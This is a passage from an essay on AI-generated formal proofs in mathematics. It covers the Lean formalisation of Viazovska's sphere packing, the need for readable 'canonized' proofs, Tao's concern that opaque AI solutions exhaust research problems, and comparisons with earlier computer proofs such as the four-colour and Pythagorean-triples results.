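Bessis's main example is Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work on the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. In early 2026 the start-up Math Inc used AI to formalise it in about 200,000 lines of Lean. Mathlib's community had been working on the same task for years, and many of its members were angry. Bessis explains that the code lacked an intelligible interface, a set of clear definitions and general lemmas that others could build on. He quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who calls the missing work "canonization". This work turns a one-off formalisation into general, reusable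 mathematics that fits with the rest of Mathlib, and it can change the definitions and sometimes the theorem.

One could reply that people need only a theorem's statement to use it. Viazovska proved that no packing of equal spheres in 8 dimensions fills more than π⁴/384 of space, or about 25.4%, and anyone can use that number without reading the proof. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so a later theorem can't depend on which proof was used. Programmers likewise seldom read the code inside the libraries they use.

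This reply works if people need only the final result, but in 2016 they also needed to know how it was proved. Cohn and Noam Elkies had earlier reduced the packing problem to finding a function with very particular properties. Viazovska built the function for 8 dimensions out of modular forms, highly symmetric functions from number theory. About a week later, she and four colleagues, including Cohn, had adapted her construction to 24 dimensions. They could not have done that from the figure of 25.4% alone. Cohn, who had tried for years to solve the 8-dimensional problem himself, considers her solution a gain for everyone because it made so much further work possible.

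Bessis also doubts that people will clean up code like Math Inc's, because the credit goes to whoever finishes first. He quotes Patrick Massot, an expert in formal mathematics, who advised young people to choose less prestigious projects that AI companies are less likely to ruin. Cohn agrees that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, but expects this to change, perhaps quickly.

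The Riemann proof is an early test of the forecast. Bessis had imagined an AI company producing a 2-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis, though he did not expect this exact outcome. The actual proof was far longer, and it seemed to belong to the unintelligible layer until Sernau's team rewrote it. Earlier in the year, Bessis had judged that AI systems could do almost none of the work of canonization, and Claude's part in the rewrite suggests that they have improved. But a readable proof is not yet a set of general tools in Mathlib, and few theorems will attract as much effort, so the border between the layers may depend mostly on which results people care enough about to rewrite.

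### Can a solution use up a problem?

Terence Tao worries that a mostly AI-generated solution can spoil a problem as a source of new ideas. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, he used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Scientists already simulate fluids every day and know the limits of their methods, so learning whether singularities can form would hardly change weather forecasts. The problem was valuable mainly because people would have to invent new methods to solve it. Tao had hoped that AI tools would help them do this and prepare the field for its next advances.

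A proof that no one understands could still discourage further work on the problem. Once someone has the answer, there is less credit for finding it again by a better route, and students may choose other topics. A partial result that would have been a respectable step towards the solution may now look pointless, even if its method was promising. If the solution is too obscure to teach anyone a new method, the field has lost a research problem and learned little from the answer.

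Cohn contrasts Viazovska's work with Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a statement about how the prime factors of three whole numbers are related when two of them add up to the third. Cohn points out that even if the proof is valid, it has had much less impact than a proof of that conjecture should have had. But many experts think the proof is wrong, which gave them another reason to ignore it. A Lean-checked proof wouldn't have that disadvantage, so mathematicians would have more reason to persevere with it.

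OpenAI's solution has so far not ended research on the Navier–Stokes problem. Alpöge and Buckmaster went on to prove the harder, unforced version, using a strategy that Tao found clear. But they had been working in the area before OpenAI's result, and the unforced version was still unsolved. The less famous problems in the October release are a better test of Tao's fear. If young mathematicians stop working on those topics, his fear will look justified even if every proof is correct.

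### What happened to earlier computer proofs

Later versions of the four-colour proof were simpler but still needed a computer. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published one that cut the list to 633 arrangements, still far too many to check by hand. Georges Gonthier formalised the proof in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq. People could follow the part of the original proof that showed every relevant map contained an arrangement from the list. Appel and Haken did this by assigning numerical charges to the regions and moving them around according to fixed rules. Graph theorists have since used this method, called discharging, on many other colouring problems.

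Some computer proofs offer much less to learn from. Avigad mentions proofs that take up terabytes. One such proof, by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek (2016), is about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no solution of *a*² + *b*² = *c*² has all three numbers in the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825. The original proof took up about 200 terabytes and contains no explanation of why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

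A machine proof can also be short and still hard to follow. Venkatesh discusses William McCune's proof that a single equation is enough to define a group:

> *x*·(*y*·(((*z*·*z*⁻¹)·(*u*·*y*)⁻¹)·*x*))⁻¹ = *u*

It is easy to check that every group satisfies it. Since *z*·*z*⁻¹ cancels, the outer bracket simplifies to *y*·*y*⁻¹·*u*⁻¹·*x*, or *u*⁻¹·*x*. Its inverse is *x*⁻¹·*u*, and multiplying by *x* gives *u*. The hard part is to show that *only* groups satisfy it. McCune's program did this in about 30 lines, but it is very hard to see how one line leads to the next. Splitting the lines into smaller steps makes each step easier to follow but the whole proof unmanageably long. Venkatesh says he could never use this definition in a course.

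Human proofs have often become clearer, but it can take a long time. Dirichlet published his theorem on primes in 1837, and Avigad and Rebecca Morris traced its rewriting through to Edmund Landau's 1927 version. Richard Dedekind published four versions of one of his own proofs in algebra. Group theorists published the first volume of a shorter proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 1994 and had still not finished the proof almost 30 years later.

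The Riemann proof looks more like Dirichlet's than like the 200-terabyte one. Its central idea comes from a method that number theorists already know, most of its original length was avoidable, and it isn't a huge list of unrelated cases. These are good reasons to expect a version that specialists can understand. It is harder to predict whether there is also a simple reason why about √*X* theta lifts are enough, because a true theorem need not have a simple explanation.
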